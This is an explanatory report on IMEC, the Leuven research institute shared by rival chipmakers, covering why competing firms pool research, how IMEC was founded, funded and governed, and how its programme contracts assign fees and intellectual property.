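# IMEC and neutral research institutes shared by competing firms

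## Why competing firms share research, and two ways to organise it

IMEC is a non-profit research centre in Leuven, Belgium, that studies how to make computer chips. The Flemish regional government founded it in 1984. Most of the world's large chip companies now pay to do research there, including Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which compete for the same customers. IMEC sells no chips itself. Firms elsewhere have organised shared research differently, and many govern the research body themselves instead of buying its services.

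### Why rivals share

Competing firms usually share research because of the cost. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) quotes an executive who said that a chip factory, or fab, cost about $100 million in the mid-1980s and lasted nearly ten years, but by 1997 cost $1 billion and lasted five. In *Understanding imec* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, IMEC's then chief executive, Luc Van den hove, said one advanced machine for printing circuits cost around half a billion dollars, half the price of a whole factory in 1997. Worldwide sales of chipmaking machines came to $135.1 billion in 2025, according to the trade association SEMI (2026).

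For a while one rich firm would pay for each new generation of machines and hope to profit from having them first. Factories make chips on discs of silicon called wafers. A larger wafer yields more chips, but moving to a larger size means replacing most of the machines. Intel led the move from 100mm to 150mm wafers, and IBM led the next one, to 200mm. Each bought or made the test wafers, subsidised the toolmakers (the firms that build the machines) and promised to buy what they built. People from both companies told Ham and colleagues that it had not been worth it. Intel took two years longer than planned to reach full output in its first 150mm factory. When the industry turned to 300mm wafers in the 1990s, developing the machines looked likely to cost more than $10 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion for the previous size, and no firm volunteered to lead. Thirteen American, European,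 Korean and Taiwanese firms formed a consortium called the International 300mm Initiative to manage the change, and ten Japanese firms formed another, Selete.

Uncertainty also gives firms a reason to share research. Several materials or methods may look promising for a given step in making a chip, and most will fail. Van den hove described IMEC's job as screening many options and narrowing them down before manufacturers commit. He added that so few firms can still afford the most advanced work that a single wrong choice by one of them could have enormous consequences. He was, however, promoting his own institute's services. *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems* (Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, 2013) likewise argued that only the very largest chipmakers could pay for long-range applied research alone, but two of its five authors worked for IMEC. The 300mm case is better evidence,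 because the firms had tried working alone and given up.

Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, explain why competing firms might agree to share research beforehand instead of letting one firm do the work and sell the results to the others. Suppose an improvement is worth $100 million to each of two firms and costs $60 million to develop. If they agree beforehand to develop it once and share it, they gain $140 million between them. If each develops it alone, they gain $80 million between them. A firm that waits to buy a licence does worst, because the owner can then charge up to the full $100 million and leave the buyer with no gain. Both firms expect this, so without a prior agreement both spend the $60 million. Secrecy makes selling harder still, because a buyer wants to inspect an idea before paying for it and may no longer need to pay once it has. This problem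 is acute for chip firms, since patents protect their manufacturing methods poorly.

Sharing research also has drawbacks. When partners sell competing products, one firm's discovery can hurt the others, and a joint project may lead all of them to do less research than they would have done separately. Katz and Ordover mention the "Smog Project", which American carmakers allegedly used to hold back work on controlling exhaust emissions. A common plan can also expose every firm to the same risk. The 300mm consortia set a timetable for the toolmakers, but manufacturers put off buying when a slump arrived and the old 200mm factories improved faster than expected. Toolmakers that had kept to the schedule, spending $25 million or more on each machine, ended up worse off than those that had ignored it.

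### Who does what in the chip industry

Few companies handle every stage of chip production. Firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm design chips but own no factories. Foundries, TSMC above all, make chips to other firms' designs. Some companies, including Intel, do both. Toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML supply the machines, and materials suppliers provide the wafers and chemicals. According to interface, a think tank, American design firms depend on Taiwanese foundries, and the foundries depend on machines, chemicals and wafers from the United States, Europe and Japan.

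This arrangement makes it harder to keep research private. Rival chipmakers buy from the same toolmakers, so an improvement that one chipmaker helps pay for can reach the others in the next machine they buy. Katz and Ordover thought that such leaks through the supply chain might matter at least as much as leaks between direct competitors. Firms in different parts of the chain also disagree about what is safe to share. Chipmakers may be happy to test new light-sensitive coatings together because they all need one that works, but for the companies that sell the coatings, the results determine who wins the order.

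A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so factories make chips in cleanrooms, sealed halls with constantly filtered air. Each chip passes through more than a hundred steps of coating, patterning, baking and etching, and engineers often know that a step works without fully knowing why. A machine that works well alone may perform poorly when combined with the steps before and after it. Chip researchers therefore need a pilot line, a small working production line for research and trials instead of volume sales. The OECD's *The chip landscape* (December 2025) covers 1,433 existing or planned fabs, of which 145 are research or pilot lines. Van den hove says IMEC has put more than $5 billion into its pilot line.

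### What counts as precompetitive

Precompetitive research is early or general enough that rivals will do it together and compete later on what they build from it. Katz and Ordover define it as research that produces knowledge no one can sell as it stands but each recipient can turn into its own products.

IMEC decides whether rival firms share research by how many years the work is from the market. In Leten and colleagues' account, universities do most of the basic research, which is 8 to 15 years away. Rival firms work together on applied research, 3 to 8 years away. At 2 to 3 years, IMEC works with one firm at a time. Japan's VLSI project, a government-backed effort by five computer and chip firms from 1976 to 1979, divided its work in a similar way. The firms ranked the planned research by how far it was from a saleable product. They did the most distant work in new joint laboratories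 and work closer to the market in two older shared laboratories. Each firm designed its actual chips separately, on its own pilot line.

Such boundaries are less objective than they look. Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, surveyed how drug companies and American health agencies use the word "precompetitive" and found no single accepted definition. The boundary had also been moving towards the market. Early projects shared data on the human genome, whereas one later proposal would have treated all drug development as precompetitive up to and including Phase II trials, the middle stage of testing in patients. Contreras and Vertinsky conclude that the industry chooses where the line falls, and they warn that joint research labelled precompetitive must still comply with American competition law. The term therefore seems best understood as a description of what rivals are currently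 willing to share.

### Three problems for any shared body

Some firms will benefit without paying. If useful results are going to spread anyway, through suppliers or staff who change jobs, a firm may prefer to stay out and wait. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* reviews an earlier study of Sematech, the American chipmakers' consortium founded in 1987. The study looked at share prices after Sematech's technical announcements and found that firms outside the consortium seemed to gain a little too, though share prices are an indirect measure and the effect may be small. Members may also shirk, but Katz and Ordover found no evidence of this in the VLSI project. They thought the clear division of tasks helped, as did the firms' knowledge that they would soon be working together again.

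Firms that do join may hold back their best knowledge. Each VLSI partner feared giving away what it already knew, so each joint laboratory had a head from one company and was staffed mostly with that company's people. Only 16 percent of the project's patents came from researchers at different companies filing together, or from the trade ministry. Toolmakers have the same fear, and Selete had to put up temporary barriers between similar machines from different makers while it tested them. A firm can also easily pay its dues but keep its best people at home. Sematech's former chairman William Spencer, speaking in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, counted the involvement of the best people among the keys to the consortium's success.

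Firms that share research also have to decide who owns the results. The two 300mm consortia had the same technical task but settled this in opposite ways. The International 300mm Initiative only tested machines, expected to own no intellectual property from that work and left improvements to the toolmakers. Selete's engineers suggested improvements, and Selete expected to own most of the resulting patents jointly with the toolmaker. Selete's members helped shape the design of the machines, but together they paid more than twice as much a year as the Initiative's members, and when the market declined they had little work for their expensive cleanroom.

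### Members' consortium and neutral institute

Ham and colleagues use "consortium" for any agreement by several firms to share the costs and benefits of future research. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing cases. A members' consortium is a research body founded, funded and governed by the firms that use its results. A neutral institute is a research body that rival firms pay to use but do not govern, and that sells no products that compete with theirs. Five questions distinguish the two, and the answers below describe each type in its pure form.

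| | Members' consortium | Neutral institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs? | The member firms, through a board | The institute's own board and managers |
| Who pays? | Members, through dues; sometimes a government as well | Client firms, through contracts; usually a government as well |
| Who owns the scarce equipment or knowledge? | Members, or the consortium on their behalf | The institute |
| Who may use the results? | Members, under common rules | Each client, as far as its own contract allows |
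| Who may publish them? | Whoever the members agree on | The institute, within the limits of its contracts |

The case for a neutral institute rests mainly on trust and speed. Leten and colleagues hold that firms will discuss their technical plans openly with IMEC because it does not compete in their markets. IMEC can also start a programme as soon as it has signed a few separate contracts, while a consortium has to wait for its members to agree. However, IMEC alone carries the risk of launching a programme that too few firms want. The VLSI project provides some independent support for the point about trust. Rival firms took part in it jointly, but an engineer from a government laboratory and a former senior official ran it from day to day, and Katz and Ordover credit part of its success to the government's role.

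Members of a consortium can in principle keep its research close to what they need, but they do not always succeed. MCC, an American computer-research consortium founded in 1982, hired a large staff and gave it a broad remit. The staff followed their own interests, and few of the resulting technologies reached commercial products. The member firms once had to stop a design project based on Lisp, a programming language that few of their customers are likely to have wanted. MCC drifted from its members' needs even though its owners sat on the board. An institute without owners on its board presumably can too, and its clients' main remedy is to stop paying.

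Real organisations mix the two types. Sematech got about half its money from the US Defense Department for most of its first decade. Firms do not govern IMEC, but they provided more than 75 percent of its budget in 2024, so it has to care what they think.

### Neutral in what sense?

Van den hove called IMEC "the Switzerland of semiconductors", meaning that it favours no company. Belgium has no large chipmaker that could dominate IMEC's plans, and he thought this was probably the most important reason for its success. Neutrality between companies does not require neutrality between states. In the same interview he said that IMEC had chosen to follow American export controls in full, though European rules were looser, and had drastically cut back its work with Chinese partners.

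A research body may also be neutral towards its own findings, meaning that it reports them whether or not they suit those who pay. This is rarely difficult in chip research, because a manufacturer wants to learn that a material fails before building a factory around it. But suppliers have more to lose when their products are tested. In an IMEC programme on stacking chips in layers, the makers of machines and materials typically negotiated limits on who else could learn how well their products performed. Such limits are commercially reasonable, but they would be troubling if the products could harm the public.

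Companies that build rival AI systems face a similar choice. They would all benefit from better methods for checking whether a model is safe. But outsiders need a company's permission to study the inner workings of its private model, and some findings will embarrass that company. Whether anyone else has reason to believe a shared safety institute's results could therefore depend on who governs the institute and who may publish its findings.

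## How IMEC was founded, and who funds and governs it

The government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, wanted IMEC to be a laboratory that would help local companies, not a neutral institute for the world's chipmakers. Shivakumar's CSIS report *Imec* (2024) traces the institute to a campaign that the government launched in 1982 to bring about a "Third Industrial Revolution" in the region.

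### A laboratory for Flemish companies

Officials thought that Flanders did excellent research but seldom turned it into products. Roger Van Overstraeten, an engineer with a Stanford doctorate, proposed a way to change that. He had returned to the Catholic University of Leuven and gathered colleagues who wanted to work on future generations of chips. Some of the founders had studied or worked in Silicon Valley, according to IMEC's own history, *Living its legacy*. Many people doubted the plan, but the government paid for it, and IMEC started in January 1984 with about 70 staff.

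A regional government could do this because Belgium was transferring many powers, including industrial policy, from the central government to the regions. Flanders used its new powers to more than double its spending on research, which had been below the European average before devolution and was far above it by 1995.

The original plan was for IMEC to work with Flemish companies and universities on technology that industry would need in three to ten years. The plan failed because Flanders had too few microelectronics companies to make such a laboratory worthwhile. IMEC's managers therefore opened it to foreign firms. They also did so because the government had asked IMEC from the start to aim for half its revenue from non-government sources. IMEC's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* dates the institute's cost-sharing with large international companies to the early 1990s. IMEC reached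 the 50 percent target a few years later.

IMEC's neutrality between firms thus came from having too few customers at home. Once most of its customers were foreign, it had to avoid favouring European ones. In 2008 it announced that it would stay out of Eureka, a European scheme for industrial research, because such projects often supported "national champions". It later took a limited part in some Eureka projects.

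The 1982 programme also produced a chip factory, Mietec, in the Flemish town of Oudenaarde. The factory lasted about four decades, passing from Alcatel to AMI Semiconductor, then to ON Semiconductor, and later to BelGaN, which went bankrupt in 2024. Its history does not prove that the research laboratory was the better investment, but IMEC could sell its services to every large chipmaker in the world, while the much smaller Mietec had to compete with them for orders.

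### Where the money comes from

Shivakumar puts the government's initial investment in IMEC at around $72 million, yet IMEC's revenue in its first year was only 6.5 million euros. Most likely, the investment paid for buildings and machines over several years, and the revenue covered a single year's running costs. Divided among 70 staff, the revenue comes to about 93,000 euros each, which is reasonable for salaries and supplies but too little to build a cleanroom. Both figures are inexact because they were converted later from Belgian francs, the currency in 1984.

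IMEC is now much larger, with revenue of 941 million euros in 2023 and operating income of 1,216.9 million euros in 2025. Public funding makes up a much smaller share than it did in the early years.

| Year | From public bodies | From companies and other customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | Over 90% | Not given | Leten and colleagues |
| 2011 | 15% | Not given | Leten and colleagues |
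| 2023 | 25% | 75% | Shivakumar |
| 2025 | 26% | 70% | IMEC |

These shares are not strictly comparable. Leten and colleagues measured public grants against operating revenue. In Shivakumar's breakdown of all 2023 revenue, 75 percent came from industry, 16 percent from Flanders, 6 percent from the European Union and 3 percent from other government programmes. If Leten and colleagues counted only the regular Flemish grant, IMEC depended on Flanders about as much in 2023 as in 2011, and the apparent rise in the public share from 15 to 25 percent comes from counting more kinds of public money.

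IMEC reports a 2025 turnover of 846.3 million euros, excluding public funding. Public support added about 317 million, made up of 145.3 million in Flemish grant money used during the year, 159.8 million in project subsidies, and 11.9 million for its branches in the Netherlands and Florida. Most of the remaining income was a tax exemption on researchers' wages, worth 37.1 million. IMEC lists this exemption separately, but it is also public support, and counting it raises the public share of income to 29 percent.

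A fairer comparison uses the same measure in consecutive years. IMEC reported revenue of 1,034 million euros for 2024, and the growth rates in its next annual report imply that customers supplied about 73 percent of that. Their share fell to just under 70 percent in 2025 because turnover from customers rose by 12 percent, while all other income, most of it public, rose by almost a third.

Joint research by rival firms is IMEC's largest source of revenue, but IMEC also earns money from doing private research for single companies, building prototypes and making small batches of chips. Its IC-Link service brings in revenue by helping customers design chips and then arranging for outside foundries to manufacture them.

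Toolmakers and materials suppliers often contribute in kind, by providing machines, materials and expertise. IMEC records the value of these contributions as revenue and their use as a cost. In 2025 this revenue was 119.3 million euros, much less than the year before. Suppliers benefit because chipmakers can try out their machines at IMEC. IMEC gets equipment it would otherwise have to buy, but no money for other expenses such as salaries. The share of income from industry therefore somewhat overstates the cash that industry provides.

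IMEC also invests in start-ups, some of which use its technology. In 2025 it gained about 42 million euros from the sale of two of them, Septentrio and Luceda. This money falls outside operating income, but it helped raise profit from 53.8 million euros in 2024 to 139.7 million in 2025. The investments complicate IMEC's neutrality a little, since a start-up could compete with one of IMEC's clients. IMEC holds only non-controlling minority stakes.

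### The NanoIC pilot line

The largest recent change in IMEC's finances comes from NanoIC, a pilot line for chips beyond the 2-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer generations). Under a plan announced in May 2024, the European Union and Flanders will provide 1.4 billion euros and companies 1.1 billion. The EU's share comes from the European Chips Act, a law meant to strengthen chip production in Europe.

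Public bodies will therefore pay for 56 percent of NanoIC, an unusually high share for IMEC in recent times. The large cleanroom that IMEC opened in 2016 cost more than 1 billion euros, including equipment. Flanders paid about a tenth, and more than 900 million came from joint research with over 90 companies. The closest precedent is a much smaller cleanroom in 2009, for which Flanders paid 35 million of the 75 million euros. The European Union's motive is partly political. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called IMEC essential for Europe's economic security, and governments with such motives may attach conditions to their money.

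By the end of 2025, the first stage of NanoIC, an extension of an existing cleanroom, was in full operation, and IMEC had bought land for the next stage, a new 4,000-square-metre cleanroom called Fab 4. IMEC has received advances for spending that will continue until 2029. Flanders has put 187.6 million euros of capital into imec EU Pilot Line NV, a subsidiary set up for the project, which makes the region a part-owner as well as a donor.

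Annual shares of income understate this kind of support because capital contributions do not count as income. IMEC records grants for buildings and equipment as financial income, spread over the years it uses those assets, so operating income excludes them too. Project subsidies do count as operating income, and in 2025 they exceeded the Flemish grant money that IMEC used. NanoIC probably accounts for much of the recent growth, and the public share may well stay high until construction ends. IMEC will then have nearly a third more cleanroom space than in 2024 and will need enough research contracts to keep it in use.

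### The agreement with Flanders

Flanders pays IMEC's regular grant under a five-year covenant that lists what IMEC must do in return. The covenant announced in 2017, just after IMEC merged with iMinds, a Flemish institute for software and digital technology, raised the grant to 108 million euros a year, according to Electronic Design's *Flemish government increases financial support of imec* (2017). The current covenant runs from 2022 to 2026. The grant was 160.2 million euros in 2025, but IMEC used less than that because it can carry some forward.

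Only about 88 million of the 2025 grant was baseline funding, meaning recurring public money not tied to a particular industrial contract. Flanders earmarked the other 72 million. The largest part of that, 32.6 million, was for building demonstration systems based on IMEC's technology, which IMEC hopes to turn into licences or new companies. Another 16.5 million was for research in response to demand from outside IMEC. The rest went mainly to doctoral students, university groups, digital projects for public policy and support for start-ups.

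The baseline grant is only about 7 percent of IMEC's operating income, but IMEC's managers consider it essential. Van den hove told CSIS that steady public money lets IMEC plan 10 to 20 years ahead and start programmes too early for companies to finance. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, because companies join IMEC's programmes partly for the knowledge it already has, and someone has to pay for acquiring that knowledge before there are any clients.

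IMEC's baseline grant depends on performance. IMEC counted the full grant as income for 2025 on the grounds that it had met every target in the covenant, and missing targets could presumably cost it money. The government also evaluates IMEC before each new agreement. The Flemish innovation department's summary of the 2016 evaluation (EWI, 2023) sets out the requirements for a strategic research centre, the legal category to which IMEC belongs. Such a centre must build on science of proven international quality, be large enough to matter and fit the government's innovation policy. Its research must also have the potential to attract new business to Flanders and support existing firms there, which was the original aim in 1984 and is still a condition of the funding.

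It is hard to measure whether IMEC achieves that aim. Patents and new companies are easy to count, but a patent may be worthless. In his budget statement for 2026, *Beleids- en Begrotingstoelichting Economie, Wetenschap, Innovatie en Industrie*, Flemish innovation minister Diependaele argues that officials should also track what patents and spin-off companies are worth. He set aside 160 million euros for IMEC in 2026. He planned a thorough evaluation for that spring and negotiations in the autumn over a new covenant for 2027 to 2031.

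### What Flanders gets back

Critics of institutes like IMEC object to subsidising research for multinational companies that employ few people locally. In response, Shivakumar cites an estimate from 2020, which he describes as independent, that each euro of Flemish money led to 7 euros of value added (roughly wages and profits) in the Belgian economy and 3.70 euros in taxes. By the same estimate, each million euros supported 23 jobs at IMEC and 67 elsewhere in Belgium.

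In 2025 IMEC spent 426 million euros on 3,564 employees, or about 120,000 euros each, so a million euros would pay for eight or nine of them. Wages were lower in 2020, but not by nearly enough to explain the estimate of 23 jobs per million. The estimate must include jobs that companies pay for, not the Flemish grant.

That would be fair if the companies came to Leuven only because of the grant. Some probably did, since public money helped build the laboratory that attracted them. But a true return on the grant would have to account for what would have happened without it. Many of IMEC's engineers could have found other skilled work in Belgium, and Flanders could have spent the money on something else. Part of the tax also goes to the federal government, which does not pay the grant. The estimate does, however, leave out benefits abroad, which may be large, since most companies that use IMEC's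 research are foreign. The figure of 7 euros is best understood as a comparison of IMEC's local economic activity with the grant.

Some local benefits are clear without such a ratio. IMEC has produced more than 200 spin-off companies, hosts the research of hundreds of doctoral students, and gives work to local subcontractors. Shivakumar adds that young researchers whom foreign companies send to Leuven may later hold senior jobs and consider Flanders when choosing a site for a new laboratory. He gives no figures for how often this has happened.

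### Who sits on the board

IMEC's two main legal bodies are IMEC vzw, a non-profit association dating from 1984, and IMEC International, a foundation that directs the whole group. The association's board appoints the foundation's directors, which keeps ultimate control in Flanders.

IMEC's *Good Governance Charter* (2008, updated several times since) sets the rules for the association. The association's members represent Flemish universities, companies, trade unions, colleges and the Flemish government. They elect the directors to three-year terms. The board had 12 directors after the annual meeting in April 2026.

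| Who proposed them | Directors |
|---|---|
| University members | Isabelle Huys, Peter Schelkens, Petra De Sutter, Koenraad Debackere |
| The board itself, on the advice of its nominations committee | Brigitte Boone, Ann Caluwaerts, Lieven Danneels, Ingrid De Poorter, Antoon De Proft, Claire Tillekaerts, Luc Van den hove |
| The Flemish innovation minister | Stijn Derammelaere |

Two government commissioners also attend board meetings. They have no vote, but they can appeal against certain decisions. Shivakumar describes an older nine-seat arrangement, which no longer matches the charter.

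At least four of the directors whom the board proposes must represent Flemish companies or foreign companies with a research department in Flanders. The charter reserves no seats specifically for chipmakers or toolmakers, but a firm that works with IMEC could have one of its people on the board. That person would have to act in IMEC's interest, not the employer's. A director with a conflicting financial interest must declare it and leave the room for the discussion and vote, unless the matter is a routine deal on market terms.

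IMEC International had a larger board, with 14 directors at the end of 2025. None were executives, and IMEC classed nine as independent.

### The change of chief executive

Patrick Vandenameele became IMEC's fourth chief executive on 1 April 2026. He began his career there in 1996, left to work as a technology entrepreneur and returned in 2017, according to Belga News Agency's *New CEO for nanotechnology centre imec*. Van den hove, who had worked at IMEC since its founding and run it for 17 years, became chair of the board. They had prepared the handover for two years, according to Semiconductor Today's *imec’s co-COO Patrick Vandenameele appointed CEO from April 2026* (2025).

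IMEC tends to choose leaders who already know it well. Van den hove recalled in an interview with IMEC that his predecessor, Gilbert Declerck, first asked him about taking over at a dinner in Portland around 2007, after a day of meetings with Intel's researchers. The board then evaluated him for months before deciding. This continuity probably helps IMEC because its clients trust it with their technical plans.

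It also leaves the new chief executive answering to the previous one, Van den hove, who holds one of the seats that the charter describes as independent. The charter bars current employees from the board but sets no waiting period for former ones, whereas governance codes for listed companies usually require a former chief executive to wait several years before counting as independent. Van den hove also chairs the committee on appointments and pay and sits on the audit committee.

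Luc Van den hove also has ties to companies in the industry. He joined the board of Cadence, which sells chip-design software, in January 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Cadence Appoints Imec CEO Luc Van den hove to Board* (2025). *Luc Van den hove*, an undated profile from the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, lists him as a member of a technology committee at ASML. These positions do not give either company control over IMEC, and they may help him understand what the industry needs. But Cadence's competitors could reasonably ask how he separates his duties to Cadence from his duties to IMEC.

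### Who chooses the research

The board sets general policy. The executives choose the research and write five-year plans, which the Flemish government and panels of outside experts review. Twice a year, university professors and researchers from IMEC's core partners examine each project and suggest changes. A core partner is a firm that joins a broad set of programmes and gets advantages over firms that join only one. A scientific council also advises the executives, and another council represents Flemish industry. The chief executive can sign research and licence contracts within the approved budget without a board vote on each one.

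Companies have more influence as customers than as advisers. A firm can join one IMEC programme and ignore the rest, whereas Sematech's members had to commit to everything. IMEC can use its baseline grant to start work that no client has ordered, but it cannot take an expensive programme far without clients. In 2012, for example, Flanders said it would help pay for a cleanroom, costing about 100 million euros, for the 450mm wafers that were meant to replace 300mm ones. Chipmakers never agreed to adopt the larger wafers, and IMEC expanded its 300mm cleanroom instead.

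## IMEC's contracts: who pays, who owns and who sees what

Most of IMEC's joint research uses a type of contract that dates from the early 1990s. Johan Van Helleputte, who was in charge of business development, devised the Industrial Affiliation Program, in which firms research one technology together and each signs its own contract with IMEC. The first two affiliation programmes started between 1992 and 1994. Leten and colleagues report that 587 companies had joined at least one by 2013, when 12 programmes were running.

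Partners in an IMEC programme share a cleanroom, and some are direct competitors. Before joining, each firm agrees with IMEC on what it will pay, what it will own and what it may see.

### How a programme starts

IMEC begins work years before any firm pays for it. For example, its researchers noticed the idea of 3D integration, which means stacking chips and connecting them vertically, in conversations with universities and companies. In 2005 they started their own experiments and looked at what other laboratories were trying, to find the most promising routes. In 2008 IMEC turned this work into a research plan and invited firms to join the programme.

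By then IMEC had some background IP, meaning patents and know-how it holds before a programme starts. Background IP also comes from earlier programmes and from doctoral research. IMEC works with more than 200 universities and patents only some of what their doctoral students discover. Companies rarely pay for research this early, because they can't predict where most of it will lead. But they want the part that succeeds, and IMEC seldom licenses important background IP to firms outside its programmes.

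An affiliation programme covers the middle of IMEC's range, 3 to 8 years from the market. Van den hove told CSIS that IMEC was strongest at work three or four generations ahead of what factories were making. The partners then adapt the shared technology to their own manufacturing processes, as 3D InCites (2024) reported from an IMEC event. Closer to the market, an improvement usually concerns one firm's product and that firm wants to keep the improvement, so IMEC works with that firm alone.

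In slides from about 2012, IMEC also drew this boundary around a firm's core business rather than by years. Firms would share intellectual property on the costly technology that their core business depends on, but not on the core business itself. This is probably closer to how a company decides, since a manager is more likely to ask whether a result would help a rival win orders than how many years away it is.

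Each contract sets the technical scope of the work, what IMEC will deliver, and who may own and use the results. IMEC started the 3D programme as soon as it had signed the first important partners, and others joined later. Contracts can differ a great deal because firms want different things. Nvidia owns no factories, so it had little use for the details of how to run an etching machine. It signed a three-year agreement to get early insight into the effects of shrinking chip features, according to Electronic Specifier.

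For some projects, IMEC uses a shared contract instead of separate ones. It publishes a template, *Collaboration agreement* (2019), for imec.icon, a scheme of subsidised projects with companies in Flanders. The template puts the companies and research groups in a project under one set of terms. Sharing a contract is easier when the partners are building one thing together and do not compete.

### What the fees pay for

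A firm pays an entrance fee once and a programme fee every year. The fees cover access to background IP, use of IMEC's machines and researchers, and setting up and running the programme. Leten and colleagues give no amounts. Shivakumar describes case-by-case negotiations, which IMEC's lawyers and valuation experts oversee. A firm that wants an exclusive licence can expect to pay more, and IMEC may ask for royalties if the firm takes the technology to market.

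Royalties probably bring IMEC little money. Licensing, selling technology and creating spin-offs together produced only 1 to 2 percent of its revenue when Leten and colleagues studied it, which would be 3 to 6 million euros on 2011 revenue of 300 million. IMEC prefers to keep its intellectual property and use it to attract partners to the next programme. It sells or licenses a technology mainly when the rest of the market has caught up or the technology no longer matters for future programmes. If no company wants the technology, IMEC may create a spin-off.

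According to IMEC's slides from about 2012, customers outside Europe provided 70 percent of contract revenue. Flanders provided 15 percent, and the rest of Europe, including the European Union, provided another 15 percent.

### Core partners

A firm can join a single programme, but the largest chipmakers have often bought a broader package. In an early example from 2000, Philips joined all of IMEC's programmes on manufacturing processes, set up a permanent department with IMEC and gained the right to use the pilot line for its own research.

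In October 2003 Infineon, Intel, Philips, Samsung and STMicroelectronics became core partners in seven research programmes on chips smaller than the 45-nanometre generation, as Semiconductor Digest reported. The firms' commitment helped IMEC set up its first research line for 300mm wafers.

According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Big five join 45nm IMEC programme*, the core partners had more say in steering and carrying out the research, better terms on intellectual property and earlier access to results. They could also follow all the programmes, which matters because a new insulator may fail only when used with a new wafer-cleaning method. Texas Instruments was already taking part in many of the programmes without core status. It later became a core partner, as did the Japanese firm Matsushita, according to Laser Focus World's *IMEC clusters suppliers around sub-45nm research*. Ten toolmakers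 agreed to supply advanced machines.

IMEC is neutral in that it has no product of its own to favour, but it sells better terms to firms that commit more, as core partnership shows. A small chipmaker in one programme may learn of a result after Samsung does and have less say in what IMEC studies next. Each firm negotiates separately, so it presumably cannot check what terms its rivals got. Firms seem to accept this unequal treatment in chip research, where the big customers pay for the cleanroom that the small ones use. Unequal treatment would be harder to defend if the programme were writing a safety standard that all the firms had to meet.

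### Four classes of results

Foreground IP is intellectual property created during a programme. It includes what IMEC's researchers produce and what is produced at IMEC by residents, the partner firms' employees who work there. IMEC sorts foreground IP into four classes.

| Class | Who creates it | Who owns it | Who may use it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | IMEC's researchers alone | IMEC | IMEC, and partners whose contracts include it | All partners, through programme fees |
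| R1 | IMEC's researchers with one or more partners | Normally IMEC and those partners together | The owners, and other partners whose contracts include it | All partners, through programme fees |
| R1* | As for R1 | As for R1 | The owners, and only those other partners that the restrictions allow | All partners, through programme fees |
| R2 | IMEC's researchers with one partner, in a side project | That partner alone | That partner alone | That partner alone |

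A partner that did not help create a result gets a licence to use it but does not own it. The licence is non-exclusive, so other partners can have one too. It is also non-transferable, so the firm cannot pass it to an outsider unless IMEC and the partners that made the invention agree. Its scope depends on what the firm contributes and needs. A chipmaker needs new manufacturing methods, while a firm that only designs chips needs to know how the next generation of manufacturing will affect its designs. A toolmaker gets results about its own machine.

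A partner that helps create a result can use it as it wishes and license it to others. This gives firms a reason to send capable residents, since a firm that sends nobody can have licences but will not co-own anything. Even so, a firm may prefer to keep its best engineer in its own laboratory than gain a share in a few patents.

IMEC acquires rights to most shared results, regardless of how much its own staff contributed. A partner may find this hard to accept if its resident had the idea. But a chip takes so many steps to make that, if each partner alone owned the step it had improved, any of them could stop the others from using the whole process. Ryckaert and Van den Broeck's *IMEC Industrial Affiliation Program (IIAP) as IPR model* (2008) lists avoiding this kind of blocking among the aims of IMEC's policy, along with securing partners' rights and letting researchers publish. IMEC also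 needs the rights so that it can offer the results as background IP to the next group of firms.

Descriptions of who owns R1 differ. Leten and colleagues call joint ownership the standard rule, whereas Shivakumar writes that IMEC holds the foreground IP and licenses it to the partners. The rule may have changed between 2013 and 2024, but a simpler possibility is that Shivakumar described what IMEC usually seeks and left out the exceptions. Leten and colleagues add in a note that IMEC would rather own a patent alone and grant a licence that the partner can pass on, because this gives IMEC more control and less paperwork. IMEC tries to negotiate this where it can. Ryckaert and Van den Broeck had already described a policy of limiting how many parties share a patent, so that IMEC could transfer the technology more easily.

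Flemish subsidy rules may give IMEC another reason to keep ownership. According to VLAIO, the region's agency for innovation and enterprise, joint work between a publicly funded research body and companies does not count as indirect state aid to the companies if the research body owns the results or receives the market value of any rights it transfers. VLAIO was writing about research organisations in general and did not mention IMEC.

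A firm suspected of infringing a jointly owned patent may itself be an IMEC partner. IMEC's contracts require the owners to seek a settlement with the firm before going to court. If a co-owner still sues, IMEC mostly stays out of the case, paying none of the costs and taking none of the proceeds. It gives up some income this way but avoids suing its own clients, which would drive some of them away.

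R2 lets a firm turn shared research into something its rivals do not have. The 3D programme developed a through-silicon via, a connection that passes vertically through the silicon. Some partners then paid IMEC to study how to use it in their own processes and on their own wafers. IMEC kept no rights to the results. Its researchers presumably still became better at making such connections, and they keep that experience when they return to the shared work, whatever the contract says.

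### What the low-k partners could see

The restrictions marked by the asterisk in R1* are easiest to understand through IMEC's work on insulators. The copper wires that carry signals around a chip are separated by an insulator. This arrangement stores some electric charge, which slows the signals and wastes power. The effect grows as the wires get closer together, and it also depends on the insulator's dielectric constant, or k. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a k of about 4, and a material with a lower k stores less charge.

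Low-k insulators are hard to use because they must survive every later step of making the chip. IMEC announced alliances in this field in *IMEC concludes FEOL installation and enters into alliances for copper/low-k interconnect technology* (2005). The work was part of IMEC's broader research with its seven core partners and aimed partly to understand the basic mechanisms that affect the wires and insulators when they are combined.

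Leten and colleagues use a low-k affiliation programme to explain R1*. The partners included chipmakers and several companies that sold equipment for depositing low-k materials, each with a different composition. All the partners learned how low-k materials behave in general (R1), but IMEC shared the performance of a particular material (R1*) only with the company that owned it.

This protection let a supplier bring an unfinished material to IMEC and learn why it cracked or absorbed water, without worrying that a competitor would show the result to customers. Without it, some suppliers would probably have stayed away, and IMEC would have had fewer materials to test.

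But if IMEC really gave a material's test results only to its owner, chipmakers in the programme could not see the ranking they would have liked of the materials they might buy. A chipmaker would have had to ask each supplier for its results or pay for its own tests. Leten and colleagues do not discuss how chipmakers dealt with this. In practice, a supplier with good results had a strong reason to show them to customers, and a chipmaker could infer that a supplier that refused probably had poor ones.

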